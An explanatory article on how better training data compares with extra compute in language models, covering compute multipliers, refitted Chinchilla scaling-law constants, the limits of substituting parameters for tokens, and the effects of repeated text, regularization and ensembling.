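# Trading off data, compute and algorithms in AI progress: how much a perfect dataset would add to current methods

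## Data, compute and algorithms, and how their effects are put in one unit

AI developers improve their systems by using more computation in training, finding better training methods, and collecting more or better data. In practice, all three change together from one generation of models to the next, so a newer model's higher scores do not show how much each contributed. One way to isolate the effect of data is to ask how much better models would be if developers kept today's methods and amount of computation but had ideal training data.

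A perfect dataset is the training data that would give the best result with a fixed model recipe (the architecture, optimizer and training settings) and a fixed amount of computation. The definition must limit where the data may come from, because otherwise a developer could fill the dataset with the answers to the test. In a July 2024 post reproduced on Simon Willison's weblog, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made the optimistic guess that each generation of models helps generate the training data for the next, until developers are left with a "perfect training set". Trained on that set, he wrote, GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, would be a "really strong / smart model" by the standards of 2024, though perhaps a bit lower on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Checking such a guess requires a unit for comparing better data with more computation, and the usual one is the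 compute multiplier.

### Tokens, parameters, compute and loss

A language model processes text as tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. Its parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, usually billions of them. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. Researchers estimate it as C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the operations needed per parameter for each token, about two to produce a prediction and four more to work out how the parameter should change. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study of data selection, a team at Apple trained models with 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. By this formula, training each model took 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

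With a fixed compute budget C, doubling the number of training tokens D halves the model size N. Researchers call the split between tokens and model size that gives the lowest loss compute-optimal. Replacing tokens with the same number of better ones doesn't change C, so the thought experiment can improve the data while holding compute fixed.

Training runs in stages, and data takes a different form in each. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across billions or trillions of tokens, mostly web text. Fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller set of examples of the behavior the developer wants. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The data for this stage consists of tasks with graders, known as RL environments. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic,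 writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that developers mainly scaled up pretraining from 2020 to 2023, and that RL became a new focus in 2024.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the right token, and a loss of 3 to about 5%. Loss takes little compute to measure and changes gradually as models improve, but a model's loss on its own training data can't be used to compare datasets, because easy text yields a low loss regardless of how much the model learns from it. Researchers therefore mostly compare datasets using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score.

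### Quantity, quality and coverage

"Better data" can mean several things. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) offers a useful breakdown:

- **Quantity** is more of what a developer already has, such as further Wikipedia articles or further coding tasks of the same difficulty.
- **Quality** concerns how well the data demonstrates skills it already teaches. Expert step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems raise it, and so does a filter that removes junk.
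- **Coverage** concerns knowledge and skills that the dataset lacks altogether. A corpus may hold plenty of finished financial models in Excel and no record of anyone building one.

More finished spreadsheets increase the quantity of data but do not fill the gap in coverage. Filtering raises quality but reduces quantity, and it cannot add a skill that no document demonstrates.

Data quality can also be judged only for a given purpose. The Apple team points out that nobody can rank a mathematical proof, a poem and a news article without knowing what the ranking is for. So the team ranked web documents by their similarity to questions from one benchmark at a time, and trained 7-billion-parameter models on the top-ranked documents. A model trained on data chosen to resemble Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, scored 72% on Winogrande and 28% on MMLU, barely above the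 25% expected from guessing among four answers. A model trained on data chosen to resemble MMLU scored 53% on MMLU and 70% on Winogrande. Data quality is therefore best defined as how much a token of training data improves performance on a stated test, compared with an ordinary token.

A test can fail to measure the breadth of a dataset's coverage. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han trained small models on public datasets from different years and scored them on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Models trained on the Pile, which draws on 22 sources including research papers, computer code, patents and parliamentary proceedings, scored lower than those trained on OpenWebText, an older and much smaller collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. Patel and Han suspect that training on patents and code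 helps little with everyday English questions. A test of legal or programming knowledge might well have reversed the order.

### The compute multiplier, step by step

Take one model recipe and two datasets, an old one and a new one.

1. Train a series of models on the old data at rising compute budgets, with the compute-optimal model size at each. Plot the score against compute, on an axis where each step to the right multiplies the budget.
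2. Do the same with the new data. If it is better, its curve lies to the left of the old one, because it reaches any given score with less compute.
3. Pick a score, read off the compute at which each curve reaches it, and divide the old figure by the new.

If reaching 60% takes 10^22 FLOP with the old data and 2.5 × 10^21 with the new data, the compute multiplier is 4. The same procedure works for a new architecture or optimizer, so the effects of data and algorithms can both be expressed as a factor on compute. In Amodei's example, a multiplier of 2 lets a developer get 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. He says that frontier companies regularly find small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes medium ones of about 2, and occasionally very large ones of about 10.

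The gap between the curves can also be measured vertically. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, call the leftward shift the access effect, since more developers can reach a given level of performance, and the upward shift the performance effect, since the same input now gives a higher level. Their horizontal axis was the amount of data. If f(d) is the performance from d units of ordinary data, then in one of their models better data gives f(a × d) with a greater than 1, as though the developer had a times as much data. Effective compute applies the same idea to compute and equals the actual training compute times the compute multiplier. A run of 10^22 FLOP with a multiplier of 4 has an effective compute of 4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is the compute a run on the old data would have needed to do as well.

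In practice, researchers can do only a few training runs and have to estimate the rest of the curve. *LeRoPE* (2026), which proposes a change to how a model encodes the order of words, joins its measured points with straight lines and notes that this overestimates the multiplier where the points are far apart. The true loss curve lies below the line, so the old method looks worse between two points than it is. Benchmark scores are also noisy, so Patel and Han repeated their runs from several random starting points and averaged the results. For The Pile, they still had to extend the curve beyond the budgets they had tested.

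Some multipliers leave out part of the compute used. DistilBERT is a small model made by distillation, which means it was trained on the outputs of a larger model, in this case BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the compute, according to a newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. That implies a multiplier of more than 30, but the figure ignores the compute used to train BERT. The post adds that distillation shifts the curve relating compute to capabilities without giving a developer access to higher capabilities at the largest budget already in use. The same caution applies to any dataset that a model helped to write.

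### Why one dataset has many multipliers

The multiplier depends heavily on the test. The Apple team's best selection method had an average multiplier of 4.7 over unfiltered web text on ten benchmarks. With the same data and models, the multiplier was 10.4 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 1.8 on Winogrande.

The estimated gain from a new method also depends on the score at which the curves are compared. Epoch AI's study of image recognition found that the estimated pace of algorithmic progress can vary about tenfold between an easy threshold and a hard one. Old methods reach an easy threshold with modestly more compute, but no realistic amount of compute may get them to a hard one, which makes the new method look enormously better.

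A single multiplier holds at every level of compute only if the two methods' curves of reducible loss against compute are parallel on log-log axes. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as A × C^(−a) with the old method and as B × C^(−b) with the new one. To match the new method at compute C, the old method needs (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a) FLOP, so the multiplier is (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1). If a and b are equal, C drops out and the multiplier is constant. If b is 20% larger than a, the multiplier grows by a factor of about 1.6 with every tenfold increase in compute.

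*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a lenient loss threshold and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. The paper extrapolates to about 77 times less at 2017 compute budgets, but this figure is much less certain than the measured ones because the largest transformer tested had only 29 million parameters.

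The benefit of better data may instead shrink with scale. Patel and Han expect careful selection to matter less in large models, which have room to absorb mediocre text along with the good, but their own runs stopped at 10^19 FLOP and could not test this. The Apple results partly support them. The best filter kept the top 3% of the text at 10^20 FLOP and, on the trend the team fitted, about the top 30% at 10^23. But the new method kept its lead over an earlier filter from 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP, so selection still helped throughout that range.

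The multiplier also depends on the baseline algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, which are transformers that use only part of their network for each token. The multiplier for these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at about 2 when measured against an ordinary transformer.

### What "algorithmic progress" has included

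Forecasters have usually divided AI progress into compute and "algorithmic progress", defining the second as whatever compute does not explain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to published systems, using time as a proxy for the state of the art. Its estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves roughly every eight months therefore includes everything that improved over time. A token from a carefully filtered 2023 corpus counts the same in the dataset size D as a token of raw web text from 2019. Anything extra a language model learns from the filtered token appears in the time trend and is counted as algorithmic progress.

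Ho and colleagues split their result into growth in "effective parameters" and "effective data", but this does not separate better data from better algorithms, since cleaner text and a training method that needs less data would both count as effective data. Epoch AI's study of image recognition measured data separately, attributing about 10% of progress to it and about 45% each to compute and algorithms. The data share covers the growth of datasets and provides little information about their quality.

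Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), calls the two-way division misleading and argues for three terms: compute, algorithms and data. He writes from experience in the field and admits that he offers no detailed evidence, but the case for counting data separately doesn't depend on it. Anson Ho has since come to largely the same view of the label. In the Epoch AI post he uses "software progress" to mean algorithms and data together, and calls the older term, "algorithmic progress", a bit of a misnomer. Separating the effects of data and algorithms in practice is harder. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets, and they judged the published estimates for data, a factor of 3 at most, too uncertain to include in their totals.

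### Substitutes, complements and the binding constraint

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if more of one raises the value of the other. Data and compute can be both at once, as a table of invented benchmark scores illustrates.

| Training data | 10^22 FLOP | 2 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 | 52 |
| Better | 53 | 58 |

With better data, the smaller compute budget gives a score of 53, which is higher than the larger budget gives with ordinary data, so data can substitute for some compute. The two are also complements, because doubling the compute adds 2 points with ordinary data and 5 with better data. Substitution also has limits. According to *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), the constants of a standard scaling law imply that even an unlimited number of parameters would cut the tokens needed for a given loss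 only about tenfold.

The binding constraint is the input on which a little more spending would currently improve results most per dollar. Suppose the better data costs $1 million and the extra compute costs $4 million. Starting from the top left of the table, data adds 3 points per million dollars and compute adds 0.5, so data is the binding constraint. Once the developer has the better data, the same $4 million of compute adds 5 points, or 1.25 per million. If spending another $1 million on data would then add only 1 point, compute has become the binding constraint.

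## What scaling laws say about trading data against compute

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters and the number of tokens it trains on. The best known comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), for which a DeepMind team trained over 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The team wanted to find the best split of a fixed compute budget between model size and training tokens, but the formula also gives the rate at which data can replace compute.

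### The formula and its constants

The law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that researchers fit to the training runs.

- **E, the floor**, is the loss of an ideal predictor. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can bring the loss to zero.
- **A/N^α, the size term**, is the extra loss of a model with only N parameters, even after perfect training.
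- **B/D^β, the data term**, is the extra loss from stopping after D tokens, with each token seen about once.

The exponents set how quickly the two terms shrink. With an exponent of 0.35, doubling N removes about a fifth of the size term.

The constants in the original paper were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart by reading each point's position and color, then refitted the formula and got constants that matched the runs much better. Part of the original error came from rounding. The 2022 paper printed β as 0.28, but the team's files had 0.2849, and the difference inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The rest came from the original fitting program, which stopped before it reached the best values, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors later confirmed.

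| | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (125) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its Chinchilla model used roughly the same compute, but has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the re-fit constants, Gopher's predicted loss is 2.00, made up of a floor of 1.82, plus 0.05 for limited parameters and 0.13 for limited data. Chinchilla's is 1.97, with the same floor plus about 0.08 for each of the other two terms. The difference looks small because the floor makes up over 90% of both losses, but Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU and Gopher scored 60.0%.

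### The compute-optimal split

Take a run with a fixed compute budget C = 6ND and make the model 1% larger. The number of tokens must then fall by about 1%. The size term shrinks by α percent of itself and the data term grows by β percent of itself. At the best split the two changes cancel, since otherwise a small move one way or the other would lower the loss. The compute-optimal condition is therefore

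αA/N^α = βB/D^β

With the re-fit constants, the left and right sides are both 0.028 for Chinchilla, so the model is almost exactly at the optimum with its 20 tokens per parameter. The original constants put the optimum at about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the ratio of 20 that the DeepMind team had chosen using two other methods.

Solving the condition together with C = 6ND shows that the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best number of tokens as C^(α/(α+β)). The ratio of tokens to parameters therefore varies as C^((α−β)/(α+β)) (*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, 2025). If α and β are close, this exponent is near zero and the ratio hardly changes with compute. But small errors in the exponents add up over many orders of magnitude. Besiroglu and colleagues find that at 10^26 FLOP their fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens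 per parameter.

### How far one input can replace the other

Suppose a developer is short of text and wants to make up for it with a bigger model. At a compute-optimal starting point the size term is β/α times the data term, so together they equal (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. An infinitely large model has no size term, and its data term alone may be as large as that sum. It reaches the same loss with D′ tokens, where

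B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β, and so D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

This ratio is 8.5 with the original constants and 7.1 with the re-fit ones, so even an infinitely large model would need at least about an eighth of the text to match the loss. Swapping parameters and data in the same derivation shows that infinite data cuts the number of parameters needed by a factor of (1 + α/β)^(1/α), which is about 10 with the original constants and 7 with the re-fit ones.

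A larger model can reach the same loss with less data, but this takes a lot of compute, and most of the data saving comes from the first tenfold increase in model size. With the re-fit constants, a model 10 times larger needs 3.5 times fewer tokens and 2.9 times the compute. A model 100 times larger needs 5.3 times fewer tokens and 19 times the compute.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel rounds the first limit to the factor of about ten mentioned earlier. He argues from this that scale alone cannot bring language models to human sample efficiency, because the gap is a factor of thousands or millions. He adds that other constants would not change the nature of the result. He is right about the order of magnitude, but the formula is least reliable for very large models trained on very little text, which is where the limit lies.

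### What better data changes in the formula

If a compute-optimal run already has enough text, more text of the same kind doesn't improve it. D is the number of tokens a model trains on, and the compute budget determines its best value. If ten times as much ordinary web text had existed in 2022, the best run on Chinchilla's budget would still have used about 1.4 trillion tokens. Training on twice as many tokens with the same compute would have required a model half the size and raised the reducible loss (everything above the floor) by about 3%. An ideal dataset must therefore improve results through better quality or coverage.

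The simplest way to represent quality is to treat each better token as worth k ordinary ones. The loss is then E + A/N^α + B/(kD)^β. If D* = kD is the equivalent number of ordinary tokens, then 6ND = C implies 6ND* = kC. The developer is therefore choosing N and D* to minimize the ordinary formula with a compute budget of kC instead of C. The best loss from C with the better data equals the best loss from kC with ordinary data, so the compute multiplier is exactly k. This holds whatever the formula's shape or constants, as long as loss depends on N and D and compute is proportional to their product.

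If k = 4 and the budget is Chinchilla's, about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, the better data lowers the loss from 1.97 to 1.94, which would take 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP on ordinary text. Reaching that loss requires training a model twice as large on half as many tokens, so the best ratio falls from about 20 tokens per parameter to about 5. A developer who uses the better text but keeps the model at 70 billion parameters gets a multiplier of about 3.3 instead of 4. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a matching result from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, that higher-quality data is best used with fewer tokens per parameter.

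With the model size held fixed, the multiplier also has a ceiling, because making each token worth more doesn't reduce the size term. Starting from a compute-optimal run, the ceiling is (1 + α/β)^(1/α + 1/β), which is about 42 with the re-fit constants and about 160 with the original ones. The fourfold difference comes entirely from two fits to largely the same runs.

Better data might instead raise the exponent β to β′, so that the loss falls faster with each further token. Setting B/D^β′ equal to B/(kD)^β gives k = D^(β′/β − 1). If β′ is 10% higher than β, then k = D^0.1, which is 10 at 10^10 tokens and 20 at 10^13, doubling with every thousandfold increase in data. The absolute values aren't meaningful, because keeping B the same forces the two curves to meet at a dataset of one token. In practice B would change too, and a developer would measure k at some scale and project from there,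 so a k of 2 at 10^10 tokens would become 4 at 10^13. The compute multiplier is no longer exactly k, since the best split of compute between model size and training tokens differs between the two datasets, but in this example it is less than 1% below k.

The experiments so far fit a constant k somewhat better, although they all concern noise. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) changed the formula's data term to B/(D^β × Q^γ), where Q is the share of undamaged samples. For language modeling, they trained one small transformer design on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens of web text. They damaged between 0% and 50% of the samples by replacing half the tokens in each damaged sample with random ones. They ran a similar test on translation with a 133-million-parameter model. A single γ fit the results at all three dataset sizes.

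In the paper's formula, each token is worth k = Q^(γ/β) clean tokens, where Q is data quality. For language modeling, γ and β were both about 0.4, so k is almost equal to Q, and effective data falls about as fast as quality, not more slowly as the paper infers from γ. With half the samples damaged, the dataset was worth about half as many clean tokens. The damaged samples taught the model next to nothing and did little harm beyond wasting compute. In translation, γ/β was about 0.7, and the half-damaged dataset was worth about 62% as many clean tokens. Bansal and colleagues, whose earlier work on translation the paper cites, found that moderate noise mostly shifts the scaling curve without changing its exponent, as a constant k would.

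In this law, Q cannot exceed 1, the value for unaltered web text, so the law covers the effect of damaging that text but not the effect of using better text. Each task also had only one model size, so the size term and the floor merge into one constant, and we cannot tell from the experiment whether better data also helps a model use its parameters more effectively.

The formula has no term for coverage, but coverage can change the floor. Suppose the test text requires knowledge that the ordinary dataset lacks. More of that dataset brings the loss down to a floor that includes a penalty for the missing knowledge, and a dataset with the right coverage removes the penalty. If this lowered the floor by 0.05 at Chinchilla's scale, a run on ordinary data would need about 9 times the compute to match the loss. If it lowered the floor by 0.10, the run would need about 300 times the compute. Chinchilla's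 reducible loss is 0.16, so if the floor dropped by more than that, no amount of compute on the ordinary data would be enough. The multiplier also grows with the compute budget, because the reducible loss shrinks while the penalty stays the same. With a penalty of 0.05, the multiplier is about 9 at Chinchilla's compute and about 40 at ten times as much.

All these comparisons require testing models trained on either dataset on the same text. The loss floor depends on the test text, so a loss on cleaned text can't be compared with one on raw web text. Subramanyam and colleagues scored the same language models on a second text corpus and fitted the formula again. The exponent β barely changed, but the fitted constant for the floor rose from 3.44 to about 4.5. That increase is several times larger than the total reduction in loss Chinchilla could still have gained from more parameters and data.

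### Training past the compute-optimal point

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. It doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which is about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers train small models on far more text than the rule prescribes to reduce the compute needed to run them.

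The Apple models of the previous section, for example, have 7 billion parameters and were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 200 tokens per parameter. If the re-fit constants held for Apple's text, the compute-optimal use of the same 6 × 10^22 FLOP would have been a model of about 22 billion parameters trained on 440 billion tokens. A model of nearly 18 billion parameters could have matched the 7-billion model's loss with about 1.6 times less training compute. But the smaller model uses about 2 × 10^10 fewer operations for each token it processes, so after about a trillion tokens of use it has saved as much compute as its extra training required.

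The penalty is modest because the loss changes slowly near the optimum. With the re-fit constants, a tenfold error in the ratio of tokens to parameters multiplies the compute needed to reach a given loss by 1.6, and a hundredfold error multiplies it by 5.4. *Systematic Biases in IsoFLOP Parabola Fits* examines a flaw in one common way of locating the optimum and estimates, from published Llama 3 data, that it misallocates about 6.5% of a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

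Training a model on more tokens than is compute-optimal changes the value of data in two ways. First, it uses up text faster. The 7-billion-parameter model needs four times as many tokens as the 18-billion-parameter model to reach the same loss, so a developer of small models runs short of good text sooner. Second, it limits how far better tokens can reduce the loss, unless they also lower the irreducible loss. The data term is about half of the reducible loss in a compute-optimal run, but under 30% in the Apple case. At a fixed model size, tokens worth k ordinary ones each still cut training compute by a factor of k, because the ordinary run would need k times as many tokens.

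### Where the constants stop holding

Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on two other datasets. On C4, a public collection of web text, the best model size and the best number of tokens both grew as C^0.50. On code from GitHub, the exponents were 0.53 for model size and 0.47 for tokens. The growth rates are thus fairly similar across datasets, as long as the model does not see its text repeatedly. The ratio of tokens to model size depends more on the method. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studies models that produce text by refining many tokens together instead of writing from left to right. The exponents for these models were similar, but the best setup used 2.2 to 6.7 times more training data than Chinchilla's rule gives, with a correspondingly smaller model.

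Sparse models, such as the mixture-of-experts models of the previous section, use only some of their parameters for each token. Their training compute is about 6 × (parameters active for each token) × D, but what they can learn also depends on the inactive parameters. A single N therefore cannot represent both, and the best number of tokens per active parameter rises as the model becomes sparser. The multiplier still equals k, because compute remains proportional to the number of tokens.

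A deeper problem is that the standard formula adds the size term and the data term, which implies that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues tested this in *Skaling* (2026) on two large grids of training runs, the published Farseer grid and their own SK-Grid at Meta. Larger models gained more from extra text, so parameters and data are complements. The standard formula was accurate in the middle of the grids but off by up to several percent at the corners, where a large model had little text or a small model had a great deal. The researchers corrected this by raising the sum of the two terms to a power. A power of 1 gives the standard law, and the fitted power was between 0.31 and 0.45 on these grids. It was much closer to 1 on the original Chinchilla runs and on code, so the size of the effect depends on the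 data.

The compute-optimal condition and the two limits keep the same algebraic form under the new law, because equal loss still means an equal sum inside the bracket. But the fitted exponents are different, so the limits take different values.

| Fit | Data saved by unlimited parameters | Parameters saved by unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 8.5× | 10× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 7.1× | 6.8× |
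| Farseer runs, standard law | 14× | 16× |
| Farseer runs, law of Videau and colleagues | 7.7× | 6.5× |
| SK-Grid runs, standard law | 8.1× | 8.8× |
| SK-Grid runs, law of Videau and colleagues | 2.7× | 2.9× |

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) also fitted a scaling law, using C4 text and assuming equal exponents of 0.353, which puts both limits at 7.1. The more accurate law lowers the limits on both the Farseer and the SK-Grid runs, so Patel's factor of ten is more likely too generous than too strict.

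Extrapolation to larger budgets is even less reliable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the standard formula fits the full set of original Chinchilla runs well but predicts the larger runs badly from the smaller ones, and does worse as the gap in compute widens. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) measured how much the formula's constants can vary while still fitting the runs. For each of four published sets of runs, they fitted the formula by the usual procedure and then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in each set, the most and least optimistic of these fits disagreed by a factor of 14 to 146 on the compute needed to reach the same loss.

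Some of that spread comes from poor fitting, since the usual procedure missed the best possible fit by 2% to 180%. Better fitting does not remove all of it, because on synthetic data, two sets of constants that both came within 1% of the best fit still differed by a factor of 75. This matters for judging a dataset from small runs, where a constant k and a slightly higher β can fit about equally well but lead to very different multipliers at the scale of a frontier model.

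## Getting more from a fixed amount of text

When text runs short, a developer can still use extra compute to get more from the text it already has. The usual methods are to train on the text several times, train a larger model on it, or train several models and combine their predictions. The standard scaling law covers only the effect of using a larger model, and it assumes training on each token about once.

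### Repeating the text

For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, a team from Hugging Face, Harvard and the University of Turku trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, many of them on repeated text. One pass over the whole dataset is called an epoch. The team kept the standard scaling law but replaced the number of training tokens D with an effective number

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

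where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs minus one, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15 that sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. With four epochs, R is 3 and e^(−3/15) is 0.82, so D′ = U + 15U × 0.18, or about 3.7U. Four passes over the text are worth 3.7 times as much text read once.

| Epochs | Effective data | Value of the last epoch compared with fresh text |
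|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0U | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7U | 85% |
| 16 | 10.5U | 38% |
| 40 | 14.9U | 8% |
| No limit | 16U | 0% |

Training on a repeated token takes as much compute as training on a new one. Sixteen epochs over U unique tokens therefore take the same compute as one pass over 16U fresh tokens, but they are only as useful as 10.5U fresh tokens. Forty epochs take 2.5 times as much compute as sixteen and add the equivalent of only another 4.4U.

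In practice too, repeating data a few times gives nearly the same loss as using new data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss 0.5% higher than a model of the same size that read 178 billion different tokens once. The team calls such differences negligible, but they are larger when measured in compute, because most of the loss is the floor, which more compute cannot reduce. If the re-fit Chinchilla constants held for this text, a run on fresh data could have matched the loss of the repeated-data run with about a sixth less compute.

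The formula is wrong when a model reads the same text too many times. D′ always rises with more epochs, so the predicted loss always falls. In real runs, the loss eventually rises again because the model overfits, meaning it memorizes its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. The team saw this in models trained for 44 epochs, whose loss the formula badly underestimated.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, treat overfitting as a separate cost. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs, and in their simplest law the loss is

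L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

Repeated tokens count in full in the data term, but each repeat adds a penalty that is larger for bigger models and smaller datasets. The constant P sets the size of the penalty. For a given model and dataset, the best number of epochs is the one at which another pass lowers the data term by exactly as much as it adds to the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

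1 + R = (βB × U^(1−β) / (P × N))^(1/(1+β))

With β near 0.37, doubling the model size cuts the best number of epochs by about 40%, while doubling the amount of unique text raises it by about 38%.

This leads to different advice about where to spend compute. The Hugging Face team recommended adding epochs faster than parameters, while Lovelace and colleagues recommend that, beyond a certain budget, developers use a larger model and fewer epochs. They tested both laws' recommendations with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. The older law's 950-million-parameter model, trained for 7 epochs, reached a perplexity of 19.3 (e raised to the loss, so lower is better). The new law's 2.2-billion-parameter model, trained for 3 epochs, reached 17.7. The older law had also been tested at a much larger scale, with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP, where its model beat the one from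 the Chinchilla allocation despite being 27% smaller. Nobody appears to have compared the two laws directly at that scale.

The penalty, and therefore any measured limit on repetition, also depends partly on how the developer trains the model. Weight decay, for example, pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step, which discourages memorizing. Raising it from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the constant P by about 70%. If the other constants stay the same, the formula above then allows about 2.4 times as many useful epochs.

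### Repeating only part of the text

Repetition in real datasets is mostly uneven. A license agreement or a popular article may appear hundreds of times in a web crawl while most pages appear once, and removing every duplicate is difficult. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, studied this case by drawing 90% of the training tokens from documents that appeared once and the other 10% from repeated documents. They held the 10% share fixed and varied the number of documents in it, from many documents repeated a few times each to very few repeated thousands of times.

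Repetition did the most damage at intermediate numbers of repeats. For a model with 344 million parameters trained on about 7 billion tokens, the worst case was a pool of about 4.5 million tokens repeated some 155 times. That run only reached the loss that a run without repetition would have reached with 67% of the compute. If the repeated tokens had taught the model nothing, the run would have wasted roughly 10% of its compute. The repeated tokens therefore made the model worse, whereas the randomly damaged text in the experiments of Subramanyam and colleagues mostly just wasted compute.

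A likely reason is that the model divides a limited capacity between memorizing the repeated documents and learning general patterns. A tiny pool takes little capacity to memorize, and a large pool with few repeats is almost as useful as fresh text. A medium-sized pool takes a lot of capacity to memorize and is repeated often enough for the model to memorize it. Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same peak in a simple linear regression with duplicated samples, so the peak isn't specific to transformers.

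The size of the effect in frontier models is unknown. The experiments used one dataset and six model sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters. The conversion into compute relies on a curve fitted to six runs, and the researchers treat the exact percentages as point estimates. The worst-case loss rose with model size, from 19% of compute at 34 million parameters to 33% at 344 million. The most harmful number of repeats fell almost in proportion as model size increased. Extended far beyond the data, that trend reaches a single appearance, meaning no repetition, at around 60 billion parameters, so it must break down before then.

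### Regularization and ensembles

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested how far compute can replace text when compute is unlimited. They looked for the lowest loss they could reach with 200 million tokens of web text. Their baseline repeated the text and used models far larger than the compute-optimal size, with the learning rate and number of epochs tuned for each size. It still overfitted, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

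Better regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its training text too closely, fixed this. The largest models needed a weight decay of 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. Larger models also needed fewer passes, with 8 for the two larger sizes and 16 for the two smaller ones, in line with the penalty that Lovelace and colleagues later fitted. With these settings, the loss fell steadily as the model grew and followed the curve 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43, with N in billions of parameters. The exponent is three times the one in the Chinchilla law, so the loss falls faster with model size here, but the benefit also runs out sooner. By this curve, growing the model beyond 1.4 billion parameters could lower the loss by less than 0.04.

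Ensembling, which means training several models and averaging their predictions, lowered the loss further. The models differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training text. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models achieved a lower loss than the fitted limit for a single model of any size. One explanation, from earlier theoretical work, is that a single model tends to learn one of several useful patterns in the data, and different models learn different ones. The models that worked best in an ensemble were somewhat overfitted individually, trained with twice as many passes over the text and half the weight decay of the best single model.

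To express these gains as savings in data, Kim and colleagues also trained the baseline on 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and used those runs to find how much text it needed to match each result.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Best trained models | Extrapolated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, strong weight decay | 2.09× less data | 2.29× |
| Ensemble, strong weight decay | 3.75× less data | 5.17× |

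The 3.75 comes from five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. The 5.17 is an estimate for infinitely many infinitely large models, made by fitting one curve to the end points of several others. The researchers expect the savings to persist with more text because the loss of all three methods fell at a similar rate as the dataset grew. However, they tested this only up to 1.6 billion tokens and warn that the fits are noisy.

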